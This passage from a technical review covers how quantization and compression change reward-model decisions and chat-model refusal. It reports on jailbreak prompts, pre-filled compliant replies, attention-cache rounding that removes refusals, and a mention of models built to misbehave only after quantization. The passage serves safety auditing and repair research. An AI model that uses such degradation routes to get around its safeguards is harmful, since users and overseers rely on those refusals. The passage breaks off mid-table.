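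They also copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. If a feature accounted for the whole difference, copying its value from the unknown question would make the model decline the known question as often as the unknown one. The unknown-entity feature accounted for 12% of the difference and the known-entity feature for 5%, and neither result was clearly above zero. The same criticism may apply to Claude, where the interventions were also much stronger than natural activity.

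Recognition might still matter if it is spread over many features. Che and Li tested this using a single direction in the whole running state, fitted to separate known from unknown names. In Llama, copying the value along this direction from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference, but the reverse copy removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. They suggest that later components in Llama may have compensated for the removal, as GPT-2's heads did for missing name movers.

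A model can also recognize that a name is fake and answer anyway. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) could perfectly separate real from invented entities using the small Gemma model's internal state, yet the model made up answers for 70% of the invented ones. The direction that best separated real from invented entities was almost perpendicular to the direction that produced refusals. Their later tests showed that this angle does not predict how easily a behavior can be steered, so the made-up answers are better evidence that recognition and declining are poorly connected.

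In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, but changing that feature alone did not affect whether the model declined appropriately. Removing 200 features raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to zero.

### Is declining always the default?

Declining to answer is probably not the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. On obscure questions about earlier facts, it was wrong two-thirds of the time and never declined. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and that refusal is the added signal,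 the reverse of the arrangement in Claude.

Pushing Qwen's internal state away from refusal turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. This is consistent with a signal that controls whether the model attempts an answer and is separate from the knowledge it would use. Pushing the state toward refusal made most false answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of them continued as actual refusals.

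In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions with no definite answer and on questions whose supporting text was missing. They measured the margin between the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. On average, the answer word was more likely on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

They describe earlier components that push toward answering and later ones that push back too weakly. However, strengthening the later group even a thousandfold barely reduced the false answers, which would be surprising if weakness were the problem. The method sorts components by whether they contribute more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not directly by whether they push toward answering or abstaining. The group labeled as promoting abstention may therefore include components that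 do something else.

### Limits of the graphs and the missing compression test

Lindsey and colleagues based their account of Claude on a few prompts that they selected because their method worked on them. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

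Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity feature reduces later heads' attention to the name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about it. An attribution graph couldn't show this effect in Claude because it holds attention patterns fixed, and that omission may be especially relevant.

No one appears to have tested whether this balance survives quantization or pruning. The closest work found, *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026), trains models to decline when compressing their stored record of the prompt has removed the evidence for an answer. In that case the model has lost information from the prompt, but its recognition mechanism could still be working normally.

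Ordinary rounding errors would probably not change the reply for Batkin or Jordan, because both are far from the decision boundary. They are more likely to change the reply for half-familiar names. In the invented example, a name that subtracts 5 from the default leaves a margin of 1, and independent errors of 10% in each of the three pushes would change the decision about 20% of the time. The chance is under 2% for the famous names and practically zero for the unknown name.

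A good test would therefore include many half-familiar names and count changes in both directions. The model would decline more questions it could answer if compression mainly weakened recognition, and would invent more answers if compression mainly weakened the default.

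## Quantized reward models: which decisions change

To count fairly how many decisions change under compression, researchers need thousands of decisions with margins they can measure before and after. Reward models provide these. A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score for the reply's quality. Developers use the scores to train chat models, filter training data and pick the best of several replies.

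When a reward model chooses between two replies, only the difference between their scores matters:

m = score of the better reply − score of the worse reply

"Better" means better according to the benchmark's label, so the model is right when the margin m is positive. Unlike the refusal gap in Qwen3-4B, this margin doesn't depend on which opening words researchers compare.

### Changed decisions behind a steady accuracy score

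In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using up to four 4-bit methods on each, for 30 combinations. They tested these on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 reply pairs, and between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped, depending on the combination. The table shows six of the combinations. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose sixteen values lie closer together near zero, while plain rounding spaces them evenly.

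| Reward model built on | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips | Got worse | Got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 4.0% | 60 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 88.41% | 84.19% | 9.2% | 200 | 74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | NF4 | 87.54% | 85.46% | 6.8% | 133 | 71 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | plain rounding | 87.54% | 82.58% | 12.3% | 258 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | 95.08% | 94.87% | 1.2% | 21 | 15 |
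| Qwen3-8B | plain rounding | 95.08% | 94.34% | 1.6% | 35 | 13 |

In the first row, 119 decisions changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.03 points, a net change of one correct decision. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) likewise reports that accuracy fails to capture changes in behavior after quantization.

The 60 and 59 offset each other in a benchmark total, across 119 different pairs of replies. Cancellation inside the model is different because it happens between components on a single input. A model with no opposing components could produce the same two numbers.

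Such an even split is also unusual. Six of the eight models belong to one family, Skywork, and in all 24 combinations from that family, more decisions got worse than got better. Random errors can produce this imbalance, because an accurate model has more right decisions than wrong ones for errors to flip. Among the smallest Qwen model's decisions near the boundary, 77% were originally right. NF4 flipped 12.7% of the right decisions and 22.5% of the wrong ones, but losses still outnumbered gains by 164 to 87.

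The same applies to refusal. A chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request can lose more refusals than it gains even if the errors favor neither side. So the direction of flips is informative only after accounting for how many decisions of each kind lie near the boundary.

Some decisions flip for reasons unrelated to quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied two models that choose from a fixed list of options. Restarting the server or changing the software around the same weights flipped up to 0.92% of decisions. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found no flips among 2,294 decisions when they reran an uncompressed model on a single machine, so this background rate depends on the setup. Flip rates near 1% need to be checked against reruns of the same weights, but a rate of 12% is far above the background rate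 in either study.

### The flip law

Shewale and colleagues explain the flips with a simple model. Suppose quantization changes a margin from m to m + e. The error e follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s, and it is independent of m. A positive margin flips when e falls below −m, and a negative one flips when e rises above |m|. The bell curve is symmetric, so both cases give

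P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The researchers do not fit s to the flips. They subtract the original margins from the quantized ones and take the standard deviation of the differences. An error that raises both replies' scores equally drops out of this subtraction.

On half of the RewardBench pairs, s was 0.87 for the Llama-3.2-1B reward model under NF4 and 1.55 under plain rounding. The law then gives these chances of a flip:

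| Original margin | NF4, s = 0.87 | Plain rounding, s = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 37% |
| 1 | 13% | 26% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |

The 6% in the first worked example (pushes of 10 and 8) comes from the same formula, with a margin of 2 and s = 1.28.

Shewale and colleagues tested the law on RewardBench and, for most models, also on pairs in which the wrong reply was deliberately persuasive. For every combination of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the flips had original margins of at most 2s. For the largest Qwen model under NF4, only 7% of comparisons had margins that small, and every flip was among them.

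The curve's shape also holds in a different kind of model. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined about 200,000 word choices by two language models that fill in several words at once. Among choices with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the law predicts. Across all margins, the curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 points in one model and 0.8 in the other, although this study did fit s to the flips.

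### Where the law misses

With s measured from the errors, the law predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. Shewale and colleagues give figures for 16 of these on pairs they had not used to estimate s, and the predicted flip rate was 1.3 to 2.5 times the observed rate. For Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, the predicted rate was 7.3% and the observed rate was 3.8%.

They do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that real errors do not follow a bell curve. A few very large errors would raise s, while most errors would stay smaller than they would be under a bell curve with that s. The published figures fit this, since the errors had heavier tails than a bell curve in all 16 combinations.

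A single s for all inputs is probably also too simple. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on the same texts. Their error sizes had an average correlation of 0.82, so some texts produce large errors whichever method is used.

A generative judge is a chat model that reads two replies and names the better one. Its margin is the difference between its scores for "A" and "B". The law predicted too few flips for these judges in two of six tests. For Qwen2.5-7B under NF4, it predicted 4.3% and 4.8% were observed. For Qwen2.5-3B under plain rounding, it predicted 23.6% and 37.6% were observed. Some judges' decisions flipped at margins of three to five times s, where the law predicts almost no flips. Refusal also depends on which words a chat model favors, so the law may not be a safe upper limit on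 flips there either.

Even for reward models, the margin provides most of the predictive power and the bell curve adds little. Ranking decisions by margin alone separated flips from non-flips with a score of 0.927, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting flips on 200 pairs predicted the overall flip rate on new RewardBench pairs better than the law did, with an average error of 1.0 points compared with 2.4. The law helped when the new data were different. When applied from RewardBench to the pairs with persuasive wrong replies, it was off by 0.6 points, while the RewardBench flip rate was off by 3.4.

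### What the flips change in practice

Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 replies to each of 1,000 math problems. The original Llama-3.2-1B reward model and its NF4-quantized copy differ by 0.03 points in benchmark accuracy, but they chose different replies on half of the problems, or about a third when ties for the top score are excluded. The final answer differed on only 4.5% of problems, because most switches were between replies that reached the same answer.

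Persuasive wrong solutions were a harder test. With plain rounding, the smallest Qwen model ranked a wrong solution first on 10.5% of problems, up from 5.9%. Under NF4, the four Skywork models below 8 billion parameters got worse on 73 problems and improved on 35, but two models from another family, GRM, got worse on 13 and improved on 41.

The effect of quantization disappeared when a stronger model wrote the wrong solutions. Shewale and colleagues explain that the unquantized reward models preferred many of these solutions by a clear margin, so there were fewer close decisions for rounding to flip.

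### Model size

In the Qwen3 reward models under NF4, the share of decisions within two units of s fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. The error shrank by only about a third, but its ratio to the spread of the model's margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10. The larger model was therefore steadier mainly because its margins were wider.

Larger models do not always flip fewer decisions when quantized. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on 31,275 questions. One 4-bit format flipped 1,108 decisions in the smaller model and 1,000 in the larger, while another flipped 1,426 in the smaller and 1,502 in the larger. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found no consistent advantage for larger models among ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Size should reduce flips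 only where margins grow faster than quantization errors.

### Do margins shrink?

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size:

new margin ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below 1. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1 point.

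Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision, because multiplying a margin by 0.6 doesn't change its sign. But it makes flips more likely, because a smaller random error is then enough to reverse the decision. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s = 1, a decision with a margin of 2 flips 2.3% of the time, and one whose margin has shrunk from 2 to 1.2 flips 11.5% of the time.

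Khan and Tiwari tested this idea on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks one of several named options. They rounded its weights to between 8 and 3 bits, and c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01. But at each bit width, the winning option's lead fell by a roughly constant amount, which grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. The random error around this trend grew from 0.14 to 2.47. The constant drop may partly reflect how they measured the lead, because they compared the winner with whichever rival scored highest after rounding. With several rivals, random errors will often raise at least one rival's score.

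If rounding scaled all of a model's contributions by the same factor, it would shrink or widen margins with little random error. Rounding in Laya instead added mostly random error, with little consistent shrinking or widening, so most of its errors were not shared across contributions in the way that would protect the difference between opposing ones.

Deleting layers from Laya did shrink the margins. Without the top eight layers, c was 0.11, yet only 2.4% of decisions flipped, so the model's probabilities changed far more than its choices. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern in compressed language models, where the flip rate follows how much probability compression moves.

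Some quantization methods shrink margins, but shrinkage does not generally explain flips. On the persuasive pairs, plain rounding shrank the smallest Qwen reward model's margins by about 41% and the largest's by 3%, while NF4 widened the largest's by 5%. *HiFA4* (2026) also reports shrinkage from rounding inside the attention computation, even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly. However, adding c and b to the flip law improved its predictions on new pairs in only 17 of 30 combinations.

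### Unsure answers and unfamiliar questions

Other kinds of decision also flip mostly where the model was unsure. When Blagojevich and Sunderland passed the least confident 17% to 18% of public questions to an unquantized model, agreement with the original decisions rose to at least 99.5%. Most of the flips again did not show up in overall accuracy. One 4-bit copy of the larger model gave only six fewer right answers across 31,275 questions, but 436 of its decisions got worse.

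Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models for social bias. On some datasets, 13% to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall bias score. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more responses switched, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that uncertainty causes the switching. Even where the overall score was stable, bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others.

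Unfamiliar questions thin the margins before any compression happens. Khan and Tiwari compared three sets of questions and rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits.

| Questions | Median margin | Margins below 1 | Flips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 5.7 | 4% | 4.3% |
| New list of options | 4.9 | 7% | 10.6% |
| Public benchmarks, unlike the training data | 0.7 | 59% | 21.4% |

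The original model answered only 37% of the public questions correctly, so many of its flips there replaced one wrong answer with another. Even so, the same rounding changed five times as many decisions on unfamiliar material as on familiar material. A safeguard that someone tests only on familiar requests could look much sturdier than it is. (Refusal in quantized chat models is the next case.)

### What a margin leaves unsettled

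A thin margin can come from strong pushes that nearly cancel or from weak pushes with little opposition. The flip law gives both the same chance of flipping if they have the same s. But independent errors can make s much larger when strong pushes nearly cancel, as in the opening worked examples. Cancellation could therefore make some decisions more fragile than others with equal margins. Shewale and colleagues estimate one s for each combination of model and method, which averages over any such differences.

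Even if the law were exactly right, its ranking score would be imperfect, because chance would decide which of two equally close decisions flips. The score of 0.927 is therefore not evidence of a missing factor either. The results of Chang and colleagues are more compatible with a missing factor. They found that the size of the running state in the original model helps predict which texts will have large errors, so s does depend on what happens inside the model. Cancellation could be one cause of that dependence, but so could many other things.

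Reward models would be a good place to test this, because their score is a fixed weighted sum of the final running state. Researchers could work out how much each component adds to the margin and then run the equal-margin test described at the start, but none of these studies did so.

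## Refusal in chat models rounded to 4 bits

Audits of quantized chat models disagree about whether 4-bit rounding weakens refusal at all. They use different prompts and rounding methods, and different judges to read each reply and decide whether the model refused. Tests of reward models don't need a judge, because a reward model's choice comes from subtracting two scores.

### Audits that disagree

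*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 quantized copies of four models and found no rounding method that was consistently safest. In the first version of the study, which tested two models, the methods ranked differently on each. Llama-3.1-8B originally gave safe answers to 93.1% of 1,067 risky questions. The share was 93.3% after 4-bit rounding with a method called QUIK, but 84.4% with another, QUIP#. In Mistral-7B, QUIK lowered the share from 84.8% to 76.4%, the largest drop among the three 4-bit methods.

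*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and precision. The largest change in refusal rate was 56.8 percentage points under AWQ, which rescales weights before rounding them, and 51.4 points under GPTQ. Under Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points. All three methods store weights at roughly 4 bits.

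Those figures come from a judge model that read the replies. For one Mistral copy, a search for standard refusal wording gave a refusal rate that differed from the judge's by 65 percentage points, so the scoring method can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of format.

Prasad and Pal (2026) reported more reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They collected about 322,000 replies from nine models, using AWQ to make the 4-bit copies. In seven of the nine, attacks succeeded no more often after rounding. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least protected model before rounding, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

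Random sampling mattered more in their tests. Chat models usually pick each word partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1.0, the share of unstable decisions reached 53% in the worst case, though average success rates changed only modestly. The combined effect of rounding and a high temperature was generally no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

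### Quantized attention caches

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the attention cache, not the weights. The cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each attention head, so that the model does not have to recompute them as it writes a reply. It grows with the length of the conversation, and servers often store it at low precision to save memory.

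The researchers gave eleven chat models 520 harmful requests and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Refusal rate, original | Refusal rate, 4-bit cache | Original refusals lost at 4 bits | Original refusals lost at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 58.1% |
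| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 80.2% |

At 4 bits, ten of the eleven models lost at most about 15% of their refusals. At 2 bits, every model lost at least half.

This count includes only refusals that became compliance, which makes Mistral-7B look worse than it is. Mistral originally refused 328 of the 520 requests. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those but refused 44 that it had previously answered, so total refusals fell by only six. Xu and colleagues call this a silent loss of alignment because the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by just 3%. It looks more like requests near the decision boundary switching in both directions, as in the reward models that Shewale and colleagues quantized.

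Qwen2.5-7B lost 465 refusals and gained only two, which churn can't explain. But its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so the rounding had damaged much more than refusal. It also made the model refuse 97% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 5%. At 2 bits, all eleven models refused between 48% and 99% of these harmless requests. They had mostly lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is different from becoming more willing to help with harmful ones.

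Part of the problem is how the rounding steps are set. The numbers in a key or value occupy fixed positions called channels, and the simplest methods use one step size for all of a token's channels. If one channel ranges from 0 to 150, the sixteen levels are 10 apart, so a channel that ranges only from 0 to 4 always rounds to zero. If the smaller channel carries information needed for refusal, the rounding erases it.

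This can happen whether or not anything opposes the refusal signal. The damage can also start in one place, since rounding only the first layer's cache to 3 bits, with a cruder method, removed 69% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on a smaller set of prompts. The model's collapse is therefore more consistent with a very large error in a part that has no backup than with cancellation.

### Three models and their quantized copies

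An audit can show that a 4-bit copy refuses less, but not whether any other disturbance of the same size would have done the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this directly in November 2026, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model and its quantized copies received the same prompts, in two settings:

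- In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts held back from earlier development and chose its own opening words.
- In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests, and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already in place. This tests how readily the model continues once a reply has begun to comply.

A judge model labeled the replies. Kaya generated them by always choosing the most likely next token, so rerunning two of the models with the same weights on a sample of prompts reproduced every reply exactly.

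Kaya used 8-bit copies as a baseline for harmless changes because they predict ordinary replies almost as well as the originals. In the forced start, the label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts for the 8-bit copies and 8% to 18.5% for the 4-bit copies. However, the 8-bit copies' overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within chance. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of damage, so Kaya looked for shifts in the overall rate.

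Blagojevich and Sunderland also found that 8-bit rounding was less disruptive than 4-bit rounding. In their larger decision model, neither 8-bit copy changed any answer that the original gave with at least 90% confidence, while two 4-bit copies changed 4 and 28 of 19,233 such answers.

The next table gives the changes in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance or more harmful content.

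| Model | Forced start, 8-bit | Forced start, 4-bit, by the judge | Forced start, 4-bit, by human labels | Free start, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before rounding and 34.8% at 4 bits. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so rounding did not make it a better judge of harm. When Kaya started the model's replies to the jailbreak prompts with a generic opening ("Sure, here is"), the drop in compliance nearly disappeared, so it seems to depend on how the model begins its reply.

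Qwen2.5-3B produced more harmful content in the forced start but did not shift significantly in the free start. Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either setting. Its free-start compliance had risen by 10 points on an earlier set of 200 prompts, but it rose by only 3.8 points on the new ones, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Why the human labels show a larger shift

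Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 6.2 points according to the judge and 19.4 according to the human labels. One reason for the gap is that Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens. Many replies opened with something like a refusal and had only begun to comply when they reached the limit. In the human labels, these counted as harmful if the reply had clearly begun to deliver what the user wanted, while the judge usually required the harmful content itself.

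The size of the human estimate is also uncertain. Kaya, the only human labeler, read all 101 pairs in which the judge had labeled the two replies differently. Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 pairs and only the original harmful in 9. That difference of 25 accounts for 4.4 points across the 562 prompts. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label, and half of those pairs each represent about 16 prompts. Most of the human estimate therefore depends on a few pairs, and its 95% interval runs from 6 to 33 points.

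The direction is more secure than the size. A second judge, trained to detect unsafe content, found a rise of 11.0 points.

### Shuffled, random, reversed and scaled errors

Let W stand for a model's original weights and E for the rounding error, so that the 4-bit copy has weights W + E. Kaya built full-precision models that moved the weights in other ways:

1. For the shuffled error, Kaya rearranged the individual errors at random within each group of 64 weights. Each group kept the same set of errors, but attached to different weights.
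2. For the random error, Kaya replaced E with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of weights moved by the same total amount as in real rounding.
3. For the reversed error, Kaya used W − E, which moves every weight by the same distance as rounding does, but in the opposite direction.
4. For the half and double doses, Kaya used W + ½E and W + 2E.

Kaya also built W + E itself at full precision to check the construction. W + E closely reproduced both shifts, with +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.

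| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled error, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random error, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of those six copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half dose | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | −17.8 |

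The shuffled and random errors shifted behavior in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. The real error produced a steady trend, with a slope of 4.6 points per dose in Qwen and −7.2 in Llama. Reversing the real error also reversed the direction of the estimated shift. Neither reversed result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the result for real rounding.

The shifts also can't come only from having more close decisions on one side, as in the reward models. If they did, the six shuffled and random copies would have shifted the same way.

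### Alignment between the error and the behavior

A first-order expansion explains most of this pattern. Let R be the share of prompts on which the model complies, and let a be the dose. For small enough errors,

R(W + aE) ≈ R(W) + a × (g · E)

Here g lists the sensitivity of R to each weight, meaning how much R changes when that weight rises slightly. The product g · E multiplies each sensitivity by the matching error and adds up the results. Although a single reply can change abruptly, a rate over hundreds of prompts changes smoothly enough for the approximation to be useful.

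Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising the first by one unit increases compliance by 4 points, and raising the second by one unit decreases it by 3.

| Error in the two weights | Calculation | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 (real) | 4 + 3 | +7 |
| −1, +1 (reversed) | −4 − 3 | −7 |
| +1, +1 | 4 − 3 | +1 |

All three errors are the same size. Shuffling the real error is equally likely to produce the first row or the second, so the average change is zero even though each shuffled copy shifts by 7 points. The net shift depends on both the error's size and how it lines up with the sensitivities.

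When the error is random, most of the billions of products in g · E cancel, but some remainder is left each time. Across the six shuffled and random copies, the shift had a standard deviation of about 2 points in Qwen and 5 in Llama, partly because the limited number of prompts adds sampling noise. The real shift is about 2.8 of those standard deviations from the average in Qwen and 1.8 in Llama.

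The effect of Llama's actual rounding error is therefore not far outside the range that random errors might produce by chance. Kaya classifies both shifts as "rounding-specific". The evidence supports this in the sense that each shift is specific to one particular error, but it does not show that rounding in general has a special effect on refusal.

The approximation also predicts that errors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. GPTQ's error in Llama had a typical cosine of 0.32 with the default rounding error and was about 1.2 times as large. If only the shared part mattered, GPTQ should shift compliance by 0.32 × 1.2 × −10.3, or about −4 points, and the measured shift was −5.2. But MXFP4, another 4-bit format, shifted Llama's compliance by −16.0 points with an error whose cosine with the default one was only 0.07. That error must line up with the sensitivities in some other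 way, so overlap with a known harmful error is not a reliable test of whether a new error is harmful.

This helps explain why audit results differ. AWQ shifted Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged, at +1.0. Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model, although another format with the same number of bits per weight shifted Qwen by 4.1 points. In Kadadekar's audit, Llama-3.2-3B lost 22.7 points of refusal under AWQ and 20.9 under GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and separately made copies. AWQ and GPTQ both depend on the sample text that guides the rounding, so copies with the same name can have different errors.

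### What this means for a delicate balance

If refusal were balanced so delicately that any disturbance tipped it toward compliance, the direction of the error would hardly matter. The real, reversed, shuffled and random errors would all raise compliance. In the expansion, this would appear in the next term:

R(W + aE) ≈ R(W) + a × (g · E) + a² × c

Reversing the error changes the sign of the first-order part but not of a² × c. If higher terms are small, averaging the shifts from the real and reversed errors isolates c. This gives (6.2 − 3.0) / 2 = +1.6 points for Qwen and (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points for Llama. Qwen may lean slightly toward compliance, but Llama's lean, if real, is toward refusal. Neither result resembles what would happen if every disturbance made the safeguard collapse in the same direction.

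In Llama, the shuffled errors produced an average shift of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, while the random errors produced an average shift of +2.5. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's average error, which might cause part of the shift. With only three copies of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

Refusal could still be brittle in a milder way, because independent errors in P and N (the pushes for and against refusal) make outcomes more variable without favoring either side. In the expansion, the margin's sensitivities are those of P minus those of N. They can be large even when the margin is small, unless N changes along with P, as the suppressing heads did in GPT-2.

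Llama's wide spread across random errors could therefore come from cancellation, but many thin margins would produce the same spread. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who showed that the refusals that break at 4 bits are the ones that were weakest in the original model. The equal-margin test could separate the two explanations, but Kaya did not measure the opposing contributions.

### The refusal direction is a weak predictor

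Measuring movement along the refusal direction might replace testing actual replies if rounding changed behavior by weakening that direction. Kaya measured how far each copy's internal state moved along the direction at the start of the reply. In the forced start, Qwen's 4-bit copy moved away from refusal by 0.80 units, while its reversed copy moved slightly toward refusal. The half-dose and double-dose copies moved away by 0.36 and 2.16 units, respectively.

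The other copies do not show the same match between internal movement and behavior. One random error moved Qwen's state away from refusal by 0.66 and MXFP4 moved it by 0.61, but neither changed its behavior significantly. In the free start, the ordinary 4-bit copy moved even further, by 1.42, and its compliance did not rise. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the link between internal movement and behavior was too weak to distinguish from chance.

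In Llama, the link was barely significant, and the double dose was a conspicuous exception because it reduced compliance the most even though its state moved away from refusal. Kadadekar found that the direction itself barely rotated, with a cosine above 0.97 in every quantized copy tested, including those that had lost much of their refusal.

The experiments that erased the refusal direction showed that it can still control refusal. But a small shift along it may not change whether the model refuses, because rounding also changes everything else that contributes to the first words of the reply. For example, rounding could leave refusal unchanged if it weakened the components that promote refusal and those that oppose it equally. Neither study measured this.

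### Likelihood and quality checks miss the shifts

Engineers often check a quantized model by measuring how well it predicts text or answers ordinary questions, but such a check can miss changes in refusal. At Kaya's half dose, Llama's average loss on harmless replies rose by only 0.005 per token, probably too little for a routine check to detect, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Conversely, MXFP4 raised Qwen's loss by 0.265, more than any other working format, but barely changed its forced-start behavior.

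This is unsurprising under a first-order approximation. A likelihood test measures how rounding error affects average prediction, but refusal can depend on different weights or be sensitive to a different direction of change in the same weights.

Kadadekar found nine quantized copies whose refusal fell by at least 10 points while their text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the quality score rose by 8.5 points and the refusal rate fell by 68.2 points, using a different refusal measure from the judge's. For all 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others.

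Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. Copies that had lost refusals tended to open their replies in more varied ways. A screen based on four such changes flagged all nine of these copies, plus a tenth that was borderline, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low risk. Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same collection of models, so the screen needs recalibration for other models and can at most be used to choose which copies to test first.

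Testing only the full-precision model is not enough either, because someone can deliberately build a model that behaves badly only after it is quantized.

### Repairing refusal after quantization

Some repair methods act during rounding. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with renewed safety alignment. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety objective to the procedure that chooses the rounded values. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety.

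Other methods correct a model after it has been quantized. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose one such patch, *Q-resafe*, in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*. Le projects the quantized weights back into a region associated with safe behavior in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*. If a correction consists of small weight changes, rounding the model again might undo it, much as rounding can undo unlearning (discussed later).

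Xu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison, which covers attention caches. They tried storing the first two layers' cache at full precision and, separately, giving each group of 64 channels its own rounding step. The table shows the share of requests the model originally refused but complied with after rounding.

| Model and cache precision | No repair | First two layers unrounded | Separate steps for groups of 64 |
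|---|---|---|---|
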